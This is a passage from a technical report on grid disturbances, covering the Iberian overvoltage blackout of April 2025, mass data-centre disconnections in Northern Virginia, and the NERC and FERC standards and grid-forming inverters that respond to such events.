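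Operators had 57 seconds between the start of the final voltage rise and the Granada trip, and another 19 seconds before the trips near Badajoz. About 58 percent of the Spanish reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's press presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026). Operators could not connect the rest in time because switching each reactor manually took too long. An automatic scheme might have connected more reactors within those 76 seconds.

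The grid began losing synchronism 2.5 seconds after the first Badajoz trip and collapsed 7.5 seconds after that trip. Only equipment already adjusting the voltage automatically could have helped in that time.

The speed of the event also revealed a gap in how Europe classifies incidents. According to a section of the final report reproduced in gruizlegal's *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), the Spanish voltage stayed above 110 percent of its nominal value for 16 seconds. The classification scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so Europe's first overvoltage blackout did not count as an overvoltage violation in Spain.

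### How far the trips caused one another

The panel describes the trips as a cascade in which each loss of reactive absorption raised the voltage and tripped more plants. The losses grew from 355 megawatts to 727 and then 928, which fits this description and gives gains of 2.0 and 1.3 in the cascade gain model. Megavars would be a better measure than megawatts, since a plant that absorbs no reactive power can disconnect without raising the voltage much.

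But the voltage had started to rise before the first large trip, as plants reduced their output and lines carried less power. This rise affected many plants at once, and some might have tripped even if the Granada transformer had stayed connected. Replaying the event with that transformer in service would test this. The panel's simulations show that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but not whether those plants would have tripped anyway. The event is probably best described as a common-cause rise in voltage that turned into a cascade, though exactly when it did so is uncertain.

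Missing recordings make the cascade harder to explain. In October 2025, the panel did not know why the Badajoz plants or most of the plants in the last group had tripped. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the final report as saying that some owners still had no fault records to provide. The final report also warns that clocks were not synchronized well enough to establish the exact order of many events.

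### Plants that did not respond to voltage

Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their active power. If a plant absorbs 0.2 megavars per megawatt, cutting its output from 100 megawatts to 50 also cuts its absorption from 20 megavars to 10, even if the voltage is already too high. At that ratio, the 500-megawatt reduction after 12:32 would have removed 100 megavars of absorption in less than a minute. A plant in voltage-control mode would have absorbed more reactive power as the voltage rose.

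The panel found that some plants also had no limit on how fast they changed their output, so a change of schedule could disturb the voltage about as much as switching a piece of grid equipment. Because of the fixed ratio, market prices and schedules also affected the voltage.

Conventional plants were supposed to control the voltage, but the panel found that several large ones had not delivered the required reactive power for 75 percent of the time. The rules did not say how quickly plants had to respond to voltage changes and set no financial penalty for falling short. Some plants appeared to run on the manufacturer's default settings instead of using the full range in the grid rules. Gouverneur's data show the difference between required and measured values for large conventional units in central and south-western Spain. He also notes the Spanish regulator's explanation that the rules allowed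 a 25 percent margin, so a difference does not prove that a particular plant broke the rules.

### Relays set too close to normal operation

Most of continental Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt networks between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on when they entered service. When the grid was operating at its permitted maximum, any further rise in voltage could therefore put it in the range where some generators were allowed to disconnect.

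Some plants disconnected sooner than that. The panel found some relays set to trip below the required voltage limits, and others that tripped instantly, without the delay that would let a brief voltage rise pass. The published summaries do not list all of these plants, but the recordings allow a rough check of two cases.

- **Granada.** The transformer tripped with 417.9 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt side, within even the stricter European range. The relay was measuring the other side, at 220 kilovolts. EPRI explains that rapid changes on the 400-kilovolt side caused overvoltages on the 220-kilovolt side. The trip looks premature from the transmission grid, but the 417.9 kilovolts alone cannot show whether the relay's own setting was wrong.
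- **Badajoz.** The synchronised recording shows 435.4 kilovolts at the first trip, though the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. Gouverneur gives slower control-room readings of 434.0 kilovolts where the plants' line connected and about 430 at the substation's main conductors. Plants required to stay connected up to 440 kilovolts would have tripped early. For plants with a limit of 435, the readings are too close to tell.

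Many renewable plants share a collector substation, often owned by a third party, so one relay there can disconnect several plants whose own equipment could have tolerated the voltage. As in South Australia, some of the settings that mattered were in equipment the grid operator did not control.

### Rooftop solar that nobody could see

The transmission operator and the local network companies had little data on generators smaller than 1 megawatt, mostly rooftop solar, so the panel had to infer their behaviour from the 317-megawatt increase in flow into local networks. Power Magazine reports that data from two inverter manufacturers showed rooftop systems tripping on overvoltage as the transmission voltage rose. Customers' equipment also draws more power at a higher voltage, so the 317 megawatts cannot all be counted as lost solar power.

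Losing rooftop generation raises the transmission voltage indirectly. Homes that had been using their own solar power now draw power from the grid, so large plants nearby supply them and send less power along the long lines to the rest of the country. Those lines then produce more surplus reactive power. ENTSO-E's presentation includes this loop among the causes but does not quantify it separately.

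### Whether more inertia would have helped

The panel concluded that more inertia would not have kept Spain synchronized with the rest of Europe, because generators tripped too quickly. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, also rejected a lack of inertia as the cause and reported that the grid's inertia that day was above ENTSO-E's recommended level.

*Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* attributes the start of the blackout to voltage and its escalation to frequency. On this view, inertia could have mattered in the last few seconds even if a lack of it caused nothing at 12:32. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency and given load shedding more time. But the panel's simulations suggest that the separation from France would still have happened, and slower load shedding would not have removed the high voltage that was disconnecting generators.

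### The grid operator against the generating companies

In a June 2025 report, Red Eléctrica said that some plants had failed to provide the dynamic voltage control that the rules required. It argued that its own reactors had worked correctly but could not replace a generator that adjusts continuously, because they absorb a fixed amount of reactive power. In announcing the report, Red Eléctrica (2025) described a series of circumstances that together went far beyond the N-1 criterion, the usual requirement that a grid withstand the loss of any single element.

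The generating companies blame the operator's planning. In Bolsamania's *Las grandes eléctricas insisten en culpar a REE del apagón* (2026), Marina Serrano, president of their association Aelec, says that Red Eléctrica ran the grid with the year's lowest level of synchronous generation and had not corrected a weakness in voltage control despite repeated warnings. A unit in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April. Red Eléctrica replaced it overnight, but decided after security studies the next morning that it needed no replacement for the rest of the day.

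EPRI's review declined to assign blame, but it supported several of the companies' points. It found that the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest of 2025. It also questioned the response to the oscillations, because they kept returning and showed almost no damping in the periods it analysed. It judged that starting synchronous generators with suitable stabilisers would generally have been more effective than connecting lines, and noted that the public reports did not explain why the operator had not used hydroelectric plants. The review relied partly on data from Iberdrola, one of the companies that paid for it.

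Both sides can cite the same shortage of reactive power. More would have been available if more conventional plants had been running, or if those that were running had performed better. The simulations show that the grid needed more reactive power, but not who should have provided it, which depends on what the rules required of each party.

In April 2026, Spain's regulator, the CNMC, opened a case against the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, for a suspected very serious infringement, along with 19 cases against generating plants, according to Libertad Digital's *La CNMC abre expediente a Red Electrica por infracción "muy grave"* (2026). The regulator said that opening the cases did not in itself mean the companies had caused the blackout. By the blackout's first anniversary there were about fifty cases, according to laSexta's *Un año del apagón*, including cases for suspected very serious infringements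 against the operator of the Almaraz and Trillo nuclear plants and Iberdrola's nuclear subsidiary.

In October 2026 the CNMC warned Red Eléctrica over coordination failures (Qué!, *La CNMC apercibe a Red Eléctrica por fallos de coordinación*, 2026). In December it proposed the first penalties, for minor infringements with a maximum fine of 600,000 euros (Qué!, *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón*, 2026). The regulator expected to close most cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, so the legal question remains open (Qué!, *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico*, 2026).

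### Whether renewables were to blame

Maturana and Blackburn (2026) report that the blackout raised doubts about Spain's dependence on renewable power and its plan to close its nuclear plants. The technical argument behind these doubts is that renewables had displaced the synchronous generators that control voltage. *Reassessing Clean Power 2030 Pathway Using Real Time Records* (2026) summarises an analysis by the power engineer Janusz Bialek, who noted that few conventional plants were in southern Spain, where most of the renewable generation is. He also listed fixed power factor and overly sensitive overvoltage protection among the causes.

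Spain's government rejected the claim that renewables had exposed the grid to a blackout. ENTSO-E president Damián Cortinas said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). Industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy (2025) said renewable plants were not legally allowed to take part in voltage control at the time.

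The evidence suggests that renewables played a part in the blackout, but it fits their defenders' account of the technology. Wind and solar plants reduced their output just as the voltage began to rise, and they accounted for nearly all the large trips. But weather did not cause these trips, and inverters can adjust reactive power faster than an operator can switch a reactor. The rules had kept inverters from using this ability while the number of conventional plants fell. Keeping nuclear plants open would have helped only to the extent that they controlled the voltage well, and several conventional plants had not.

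Since early 2026, Spain has allowed renewable plants to take part in dynamic voltage control once the operator has approved them. Red Eléctrica has also run more gas plants since the day after the blackout. LaSexta puts the cost of this at 666 million euros through March 2026, or about 4 cents a day for a household using 300 kilowatt-hours a month.

### What the panel recommended

The panel recommended that generators use voltage control instead of a fixed power factor wherever possible, and that operators automate their reactors. It advised Spain to keep its 400-kilovolt network between 380 and 420 kilovolts, which would restore a margin of at least 15 kilovolts below the level at which plants may disconnect. It also called for limits on rapid changes in output, better damping and monitoring of oscillations, and high-voltage ride-through for small solar systems.

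The panel recommended checking generators' relay settings and investigating every unexpected trip during normal operation. Investigating trips may be the more useful measure because it can expose a bad setting that the owner does not know about. The panel also recommended that defence plans respond to rapid voltage changes and that load-shedding relays avoid disconnecting districts that are sending power into the grid. The recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to monitor whether anyone follows them.

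*The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes a method for detecting the danger before the first trip. It simulates the next possible trip, change in output or switching action, and checks whether the voltage at any relay would pass its setting before the controls could respond. In tests on four standard model grids and a 2,000-node model that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it identified every event that led to a further trip within the relays' time window. Using the method requires knowing the relays' actual settings, and in Spain many of these differed from what the rules specified.

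### North Macedonia

North Macedonia lost power almost nationwide early on Sunday 18 May 2025, less than three weeks after the Iberian blackout. Its grid operator, MEPSO, also attributed the outage to very high voltage on the 400-kilovolt network. Demand is low at that hour, so lines are lightly loaded and produce surplus reactive power. Solar plants generate almost nothing then, so a sudden drop in solar output, which contributed to the voltage rise in Spain, is unlikely to have caused the one in North Macedonia.

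## Data centres that leave the grid together

The equipment that disconnected in the events described so far mostly belonged to power stations, but large customers can also disturb a grid by disconnecting all at once. At 7:56 am on 22 July 2026, part of a conductor came loose on a transmission line in Northern Virginia, and within two minutes data centres drawing about 3,800 megawatts had switched to backup power. Two earlier faults in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, had each removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand.

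### How a backup supply responds to a voltage dip

Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which measure the incoming voltage and switch to stored energy within milliseconds when it drops too far. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, on the July 2024 event, describes the main designs. Some data centres use central battery units of 2 to 5 megawatts, and others put a small unit of 3 to 4 kilowatts in every rack of computers. The batteries last only long enough to cover a short dip or the time a backup generator takes to start. A third design uses a flywheel, which supplies power while a diesel engine starts.

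A battery unit normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers, so a single dip interrupts demand only briefly. A flywheel unit starts its engine at the first dip, and staff typically have to transfer the load back by hand.

Many data centres also count voltage disturbances. If these reach a set number within a set time, typically three in one minute, the site moves to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it manually. Bauer (2025), in *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts*, calls this "3 strikes you're out". South Australia's wind turbines followed the same logic, riding through each dip until a counter stopped them, but a data centre keeps working after it leaves the grid.

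The counter makes sense for the owner because several dips in a minute may mean the supply is about to fail altogether, and repeated transfers use up the batteries. If the data centre leaves early, the owner burns some diesel fuel, while the grid is left with surplus power.

### What happens when demand disappears

Losing demand has the opposite effect on frequency from losing a power station. The generators are suddenly producing more than customers use, so their rotors speed up and the frequency rises. The formula for RoCoF still applies, with the lost demand in place of the lost generation.

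The voltage rises as well, because lines that carry less power absorb less reactive power, as happened in Spain in 2025. Operators connect capacitor banks to support the voltage when demand is high, and these raise it further if they stay connected. Their reactive power grows with the square of the voltage, so when the voltage is 7 percent above normal they supply about 14 percent more than usual.

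Backup supplies can respond to high voltage too, so a cascade like the one in Spain is possible, with customers disconnecting instead of generators.

### July 2024: six dips and a limit of three

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line and left a permanent short circuit. Breakers at the two ends disconnected the line and then reconnected it automatically several times. Network companies reclose lines this way because many faults, such as lightning flashovers, disappear once the current stops. This fault remained, so each reconnection caused another voltage dip. The times in the table come from NERC's review.

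| Dip | Time after the first | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 seconds | Arrester fails | 42 milliseconds |
| 2 | 0.5 seconds | Both ends reconnect | 66 milliseconds |
| 3 | 15.9 seconds | First end reconnects | 58 milliseconds |
| 4 | 21.3 seconds | Second end reconnects | 50 milliseconds |
| 5 | 76.2 seconds | First end reconnects | 66 milliseconds |
| 6 | 81.7 seconds | Second end reconnects | 59 milliseconds |

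Voltage in the area fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal during the dips, which lasted about a third of a second in total. Relays cleared every fault correctly, and no utility equipment disconnected a data centre. Even so, about 1,500 megawatts of demand, all of it from data centres, left the grid.

About 1,260 megawatts of load disconnected at the third dip and stayed off the grid for hours. NERC attributes most of the loss to repeated reclosing combined with the counters. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle. The voltage reached 107 percent of normal, and operators disconnected capacitor banks to lower it.

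Small changes by either the data centres or the network company could have avoided most of this. At most four dips fell within any one minute, so a counter with a limit of five would not have reached its limit. If the network company had tried to reconnect the line only once, there would have been only two dips, too few to trigger even a counter with a limit of three. NERC therefore advised grid companies to consider sensitive customers when they set up reclosing.

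The loss was a common-cause response, since each site counted the same voltage dips on the network. Some sites could have left because others had raised the voltage by disconnecting, but the jump in lost load at the third dip matches the typical counter setting too closely for this to explain most of the loss.

### July 2026: nearly the same sequence, a larger loss

The 2026 event happened on the grid run by PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States. *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives PJM's account and preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. One of the paired wires on a 230-kilovolt line pulled out of its sleeve, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. The loose wire caused a short circuit between two phases just outside a substation.

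Relays cleared the fault within two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), both initially and after each attempt to reconnect. One data centre also fed current back into the fault three times. The table is based on Dominion's log.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | The line trips, reconnects at once and trips again |
| 07:56:15 | Control room receives abnormal-voltage alarms |
| 07:56:25 | One end reconnects and trips |
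| 07:56:30 | The other end reconnects and trips |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand leaves the grid |
| 07:57:25 | First end reconnects and trips for good |
| 07:57:30 | Second end reconnects and trips for good |
| 07:57:40 | A further 1,099 MW leaves; a capacitor bank disconnects |
| 07:57:54–07:58:14 | Two more capacitor banks disconnect |
| 07:59:05–07:59:55 | Two reactors connect to absorb reactive power |

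The delayed attempts to reconnect came 16, 21, 76 and 81 seconds after the first fault, almost exactly as in 2024. The first loss came three seconds after the fourth dip. If the log is accurate to within a few seconds, this would fit counters with a limit of three or four. PJM attributed the loss more generally to the data centres' "voltage ride-through performance", so other settings may have contributed.

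Demand in Dominion's area fell from 17,448 to 13,579 megawatts, a drop of 22 percent. The frequency reached 60.092 Hz. The surplus flowed into neighbouring grids, and PJM's exports rose from about 2,100 to 5,300 megawatts in half a minute. McLaughlin (2026) reported in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid* that a network of household sensors had recorded voltage disturbances in the eastern United States and as far west as Chicago.

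Automatic equipment and operators both helped bring the voltage down. Capacitor banks tripped on overvoltage, and nearby generators automatically adjusted their reactive power. One generator shifted its reactive power by 266 megavars in the direction that lowers voltage. Operators also switched equipment by hand, and PJM ordered power stations to reduce their output. The imbalance between supply and demand returned to its permitted range within nine minutes, while NERC's standard allows 30. The data centres moved their load back to the grid within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024.

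The frequency was never close to a dangerous level. If it rises in proportion to the lost demand, and if both events began at 60 Hz, a loss of roughly 16,000 to 21,000 megawatts would be needed to raise it by half a hertz. Voltage would probably become dangerous first, because it depends on local conditions and the data centres are close together. Dominion puts the maximum demand of the two main groups, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, at 4,248 and 2,186 megawatts. The July loss was about 60 percent of what they could draw if they peaked together.

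### Whether the first loss caused the second

PJM says that the first data centres to leave the grid raised the voltage, which made others transfer as well. On that account, the first loss was a common-cause response and the second was a trip cascade. The cascade's gain was 1,099/2,970, or 0.37, low enough for it to die out by itself.

Dominion's log is also consistent with another explanation. The last two attempts to reconnect the line caused two more dips, the later one ten seconds before the second loss. A data centre with a limit of five or six dips in two minutes would have left the grid at about that moment even if all the others had stayed. In that case, a higher limit or fewer attempts to reconnect the line would have kept it connected, but better voltage control would not have.

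The timing is also uncertain. PJM's figures show demand across its grid falling from 99,984 to 96,205 megawatts by 07:56:45, almost a minute before the time Dominion gives for the second loss. The two companies may have recorded the same changes with different delays. Settling the question would require recordings from each data centre of the voltage it measured and the setting it reached.

The published totals differ as well. PJM and Dominion both give about 3,800 megawatts for the whole event, but the two steps in the log add up to 4,069. Some of the first group may have returned before the second left. Henry, in *Large Load Risk*, gives roughly 3,000 megawatts, and Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, gives a similar figure. Both were probably counting only the first step of 2,970 megawatts. Early estimates were also lower. The Energy News Beat, in *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted,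 But Sends A Huge Warning*, cited about 3,100 megawatts.

### Data centres that the models cannot represent

Grid planners had little ability to predict these losses. According to SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers' electricity demand*, NERC evaluated 33,282 megawatts of operating data-centre load and found that grid models could not predict how about 25,504 megawatts, or 77 percent, would behave in a disturbance. Planners could not tell whether this load would disconnect or stay connected. The figure comes from NERC's report on replies to its September 2025 alert.

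NERC's next alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), came out on 4 May and drew on the same replies. In it, NERC asks planners to collect the settings of backup supplies, the voltage and delay at which a site leaves the grid, and the conditions for its return. NERC also asks for the share of the site's load that is cooling equipment, whose motors respond differently from computers, and for the site's purpose, such as AI training or cryptocurrency mining.

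To predict the 2024 loss, planners would have had to collect the settings and simulate the whole reclosing sequence with the counter in the model. A simulation of only one fault would show a data centre with a counter disconnecting from the grid briefly and then reconnecting.

The alert also recommends tests before a new data centre begins operating, including raising and lowering its voltage by 10 percent where possible. This test could show whether a site is sensitive to moderately high voltage. It would reveal little about how the site responds to dips to 25 percent of normal, and it would not check the effect of a counter unless the engineers repeated it quickly enough. Fault recorders, which the alert also calls for, would capture real dips, but only after the data centre had joined the grid.

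### Rules for computing loads

At the time of the July 2026 event, no NERC standard applied to data centres, and NERC did not register their owners. NERC therefore addressed its May alert to grid operators, planners and network companies. They had to acknowledge the alert and report back by 3 August, but faced no penalty for leaving its seven "essential actions" undone. *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says NERC issued the alert because load losses and large oscillations were developing within seconds, leaving operators little or no time to respond.

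Six days before the Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves NERC's standards, ordered NERC to write binding rules for computing loads. *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) directs NERC to file the first standards by 31 December 2026 and a plan for further ones by 1 March 2027. FERC also expects rule changes by the end of 2026 that would let NERC register the companies responsible for these loads. NERC already planned to file by the end of the year, but FERC wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines".

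PJM said in August that the first phase would require network companies to set connection requirements for computing sites and would require planners to specify the data they need for their models. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) lists three new standards in the project, CLO-001 to CLO-003, and two existing ones, FAC-001 and FAC-002.

The first phase omits the rule most relevant to the Virginia losses, which would set a minimum voltage dip that a data centre must ride through. PJM expected that rule in 2027, although NERC (2026) had told the Texas industry in August that ride-through was a high priority. A NERC working group published a draft on 30 July that would set minimum requirements for voltage ride-through and the recovery of demand after a fault, and let regions impose stricter limits.

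NERC raised the size at which a site would need to register during the drafting. Its May draft covered sites of 20 megawatts or more connected at 60 kilovolts. By August, the threshold was 50 megawatts at 100 kilovolts or above. This spares many smaller owners the cost of compliance, but many small sites with the same backup supplies could still disconnect together, as Germany's rooftop inverters could have done.

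PJM worked on its own rules in parallel. Its *Draft of Ride Through Tariff and Manual Revisions for Large Computational Loads* (2026), dated 1 September, would apply to existing sites expanded to 50 megawatts or more, or otherwise substantially modified, on or after 1 November 2026. It had a separate category for loads that had begun or completed a connection study, or signed an agreement, before that date. The final rules' treatment of such loads matters a great deal because all 3,800 megawatts that left the grid in July came from data centres already in operation.

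Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, had already drafted ride-through requirements for large electronic loads by November 2025. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026), ERCOT also introduced detailed modelling requirements to check that these loads could comply.

In November 2026, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2 December 2026). NERC's standards become enforceable only once FERC approves them.

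### The industry's objections

The Data Center Coalition, a trade group, responded to the May alert by asking NERC not to single out one industry. In a statement to SAN, Aaron Tinjum, the coalition's vice president of energy, also asked for guidance that reflects "the technical capabilities and limitations of data center equipment". The coalition argues that data centres can help the grid by encouraging companies to build new generation.

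After the July event, however, Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centres were "too sensitive" and should not have disconnected for a fault that relays had cleared normally. He compared them to the solar and wind plants whose inverters had once tripped during minor disturbances. Grid authorities had already asked generators to ride through similar faults, which weakens the complaint about unequal treatment.

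The objection about equipment limits is harder to dismiss, because cooling systems, like computers, are sensitive to voltage, and batteries can bridge only short interruptions. NERC's alert allows for this by asking network companies to help customers improve their ride-through only "up to equipment capability limitations". However, the counter that limits the number of voltage dips is a control setting rather than an equipment limit. In the 2024 event, grid voltage was low for a total of a third of a second, and battery units normally return their load to the grid after each such dip. Owners who want to keep a limit of three dips would need to show what equipment a fourth would damage.

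New power stations could help supply connected data centres, but they would not solve the problem of data centres disconnecting together, because a sudden loss of demand leaves too much generation on the grid. During such a loss, they would help only if they could reduce their output quickly and absorb reactive power.

The data centres' owners could fairly argue that the network contributed to these events. In both July events, automatic equipment reconnected a line with a permanent fault several times, exposing every customer nearby to six dips. Fewer attempts would cause fewer dips, but would also leave some lines out of service after their faults had cleared. The network company and the owners would have to choose their settings together, and the company cannot know how many attempts are safe until the owners disclose their data centres' settings.

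## Preventing fast interactions: models, standards and grid-forming inverters

When the largest generator on the Hawaiian island of Kauaʻi tripped in November 2021, frequency and voltage across the island oscillated at 18 to 20 Hz for about a minute. Engineers replayed the trip in the local utility's only computer model of its grid, but the oscillation did not appear. Hoke, Dong and colleagues write in *Field Verification of Grid-Forming Inverter-Based Power Plant Performance for Transmission System Reliability* (2026) that they had expected this, because the standard kind of grid simulation is not built for anything that fast.

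### What conventional simulations leave out

Standard planning software describes the voltage at each point by a size and an angle, as if it were always a smooth wave at the grid's normal frequency. It usually also treats the three phases as identical and assumes that currents in the lines settle at once. These simplifications let a computer simulate a continental grid in steps of a few milliseconds. The results are good for the rotors of large generators, which swing against one another about once a second. But because the software in effect averages over each cycle, it leaves out one-millisecond voltage spikes like those that tripped Californian inverters in 2017, so an inverter set to trip on such a spike stays connected in the simulation.

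Plant models often leave out protection too. The models of South Australia's wind farms, for example, left out the counters. Guttromson and Behnke (2020), in *Momentary Cessation*, describe a similar gap in American models. Between 2009 and 2014, an industry group developed the generic solar model that most planners in sunny regions later adopted. Few North American inverters used momentary cessation at the time, so the model had no function for it. Planners could roughly approximate it with a table of voltages and currents, but the model could not delay the return of reactive current. In models of the western grid, the faults that led to the Blue Cut and Canyon 2 losses disconnected no large solar plants.

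### Simulating the wave itself

An electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current on each phase from one instant to the next. Engineers can connect the manufacturer's own control software to it, so the phase-locked loop and the relays respond to a distorted wave much as they would in the field. These simulations take a lot of computing time. If each step covers 50 microseconds, simulating one second takes 20,000 steps, 80 times as many as with 4-millisecond steps, and each step involves more equations.

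Kauaʻi's grid has fewer than 80 nodes, and only seven synchronous generators were running, so Hoke and colleagues could model all of it. For Maui, engineers had to split the simulation across 32 processor cores to keep it manageable. *Interactive Power to Frequency Dynamics Between Grid-Forming Inverters and Synchronous Generators* (2021) calls the result one of the largest validated EMT models to date. Planners of a continental grid have to choose which area to simulate in this detail, and they can miss an interaction that crosses that area's boundary.

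Secrecy is another obstacle, because manufacturers usually supply their control code as a "black box" that hides its workings. Hoke and colleagues had such models for two of Kauaʻi's four large battery plants and used generic ones for the other two. They could not change the phase-locked loop in the black box without the manufacturer's help. Manufacturers, in turn, don't always learn how their products perform in the field, according to O'Neil's *With Inverters, an Island Adapts to Changing Physics of Power Grids* (2026).

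Even a manufacturer's model can misrepresent a plant if someone has changed the settings on site. Hoke and colleagues could not determine some of the settings in use during the event, so they adjusted the model until it matched the recordings. As in West Murray, such a match could identify the wrong source. Their diagnosis is more convincing because two methods that used only recordings identified the same two plants.

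### Binding rules for inverter-based plants

American regulators relied on voluntary advice for years, but it did not prevent the second loss of generation near Odessa. In October 2023, FERC directed NERC in Order 901 to write binding standards for data sharing, model validation, planning and operational studies, and plant performance. FERC noted that the industry had known about the problem since at least 2016. The performance standards were due by 4 November 2024, those on data and models a year later, and those on studies by 4 November 2026.

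NERC filed three new standards in November 2024, and FERC had approved all of them by July 2025, according to Henry's *IBR Standards Under FERC Order 901*. In May 2025, while FERC was still considering the ride-through standard, NERC issued an alert asking owners, planners and network companies to improve the performance and modelling of inverter-based plants. Companies had to reply to the alert, but its recommended actions, unlike the standards, were not enforceable.

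The table draws on FERC's 2025 order approving the ride-through standard, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through*, and on a summary in pv magazine by the compliance consultant Joel Firestone.

| Standard | What the owner must do | Compliance date |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-028-1 | Record the voltage and current wave during faults, at least 64 times per cycle, and log the operation of circuit breakers | Depends on the plant's size and status |
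| PRC-029-1 | Keep the plant connected and operating within set ranges of voltage and frequency | 1 October 2026; 1 January 2027 for smaller plants |
| PRC-030-1 | Find the cause of any unexpected loss of all output, or change of at least 20 MW and 10 percent of capacity within four seconds, and correct it or justify not doing so | 1 October 2026; 1 January 2027 for smaller plants |

The smaller plants are those below the size at which NERC's standards traditionally applied, down to 20 megavolt-amperes connected at 60 kilovolts or more.

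PRC-028 should end the kind of infrequent recording found at San Fernando, where some plants had stored their output only once a minute. It requires fault recorders to be accurate to within a millisecond, which is about 6 degrees of an 18 Hz oscillation. But it allows an error of 100 milliseconds in the inverters' dynamic data, almost two cycles at that frequency, so those data alone could not show which inverter began to oscillate first.

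Compliance with PRC-029 depends on how a plant performs in real disturbances rather than on its documented relay settings. The standard restricts momentary cessation and requires the plant to restore its pre-fault output after a fault. The plant must ride through voltage angle jumps of up to 25 degrees, which is larger than the 18-degree jump that produced a false reading of 57 Hz in the Blue Cut example. It must also withstand a RoCoF of 5 Hz per second, slightly less than the roughly 6 Hz per second in South Australia's collapse.

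The rule allows a plant to trip once the voltage has deviated more than four times within ten seconds. In South Australia, no more than three of the six dips fell within any ten-second period, so the rule would not have allowed wind turbines to stop merely for reaching a limit of two or five dips in two minutes.

PRC-030 is meant to expose faulty settings after they first cause trouble. Its threshold is better at catching a large failure at one plant than small failures at many. A 400-megawatt plant could lose 39 megawatts without reaching the threshold, so fifty such plants responding to one fault could together lose nearly 2,000 megawatts without any of them reaching it.

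### Exemptions and the IEEE standard

Owners of plants in service when PRC-029 takes effect can claim an exemption if their hardware cannot meet part of the standard. They must document the limitation, and it does not qualify if they could remove it by changing a software setting. The exemption covers only the voltage range, frequency range or number of dips that the hardware cannot handle, and it ends when the owner replaces the hardware.

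NERC's drafting team argued that making owners rebuild existing plants would be unreasonable and might itself harm reliability. Clean-energy associations said that a large share of existing plants could not meet the frequency requirements, so the grid might run short of power without an exemption. Louisiana's utility regulator objected that the exemption favoured owners of older plants and threatened reliability. FERC sided with NERC but ordered a report on the exemptions' effect, due 18 months after the deadline for owners to request them.

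Confidentiality may be the weak point. Owners must give grid operators and planners the information supporting an exemption, except for anything the manufacturer considers proprietary. Planners could then know that a plant has a limit without being able to check why, even though exempt plants are among those they most need to model correctly.

Two disputes remained open when FERC approved the standard. Developers said that equipment at some wind farms connected by direct-current cables could overheat if the farms had to meet the full voltage requirement. They also wanted exemptions for projects that had already ordered equipment but would enter service too late to qualify. The wind developer Ørsted asked FERC to send the standard back, warning of delayed and cancelled projects. FERC gave NERC until August 2026 to decide whether and how to accommodate either group.

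Many of these requirements resemble IEEE 2800-2022, a voluntary standard for inverter-based plants on transmission grids. NERC adopted that standard's terms for the ranges in which a plant must stay connected. After industry objections, NERC rejected ride-through ranges stricter than those in the IEEE standard, but it still described PRC-029 as stricter overall. PRC-029 may be stricter because, according to critics, it omits some of the IEEE standard's exceptions, such as those for protecting equipment during severe voltage imbalance. One group of western state regulators wanted full compliance with IEEE 2800 to count as compliance with PRC-029. FERC left such choices to NERC and declined Tesla's request to require grid-forming capability in new plants where feasible.

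### Responding to an angle jump without measuring it

A grid-following inverter has to measure a change before it can respond. A grid-forming inverter responds sooner because it holds the angle of its own voltage nearly constant for the first few cycles. When the grid's angle shifts, the difference between the two angles changes at once, and so does the power:

P = V × U × sin(δ) / X

Here V is the inverter's internal voltage, U the grid voltage, δ the angle between them and X the impedance. V, U and X are expressed as fractions of their rated values. With both voltages at 1 and X = 0.3, an inverter sending half its rated power is 8.6 degrees ahead of the grid. If another generator trips and the grid's angle falls back by 10 degrees, the difference grows to 18.6 degrees and the inverter's output rises to 106 percent of its rating, without any controller having to calculate the increase. A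 synchronous generator responds in the same way, through the physical position of its rotor.

The inverter then adjusts its angle more slowly to stay in step with the grid. In droop-based control, it lowers its frequency slightly as its output rises, which lets it share the load with other plants. A virtual synchronous machine simulates a rotor, so its frequency changes more slowly when it is set to have more inertia. Both types need spare energy to raise their output, so most grid-forming plants use batteries. A solar plant already sending all its available power cannot send more.

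The response also has to stay within the current that the transistors can carry. If the grid's angle in the example fell back by 20 degrees instead of 10, holding the voltage would take about 1.65 times the rated current. An inverter limited to 1.2 times the rated current can no longer hold its voltage and angle, so it supports the grid less than the formula predicts and may trip.

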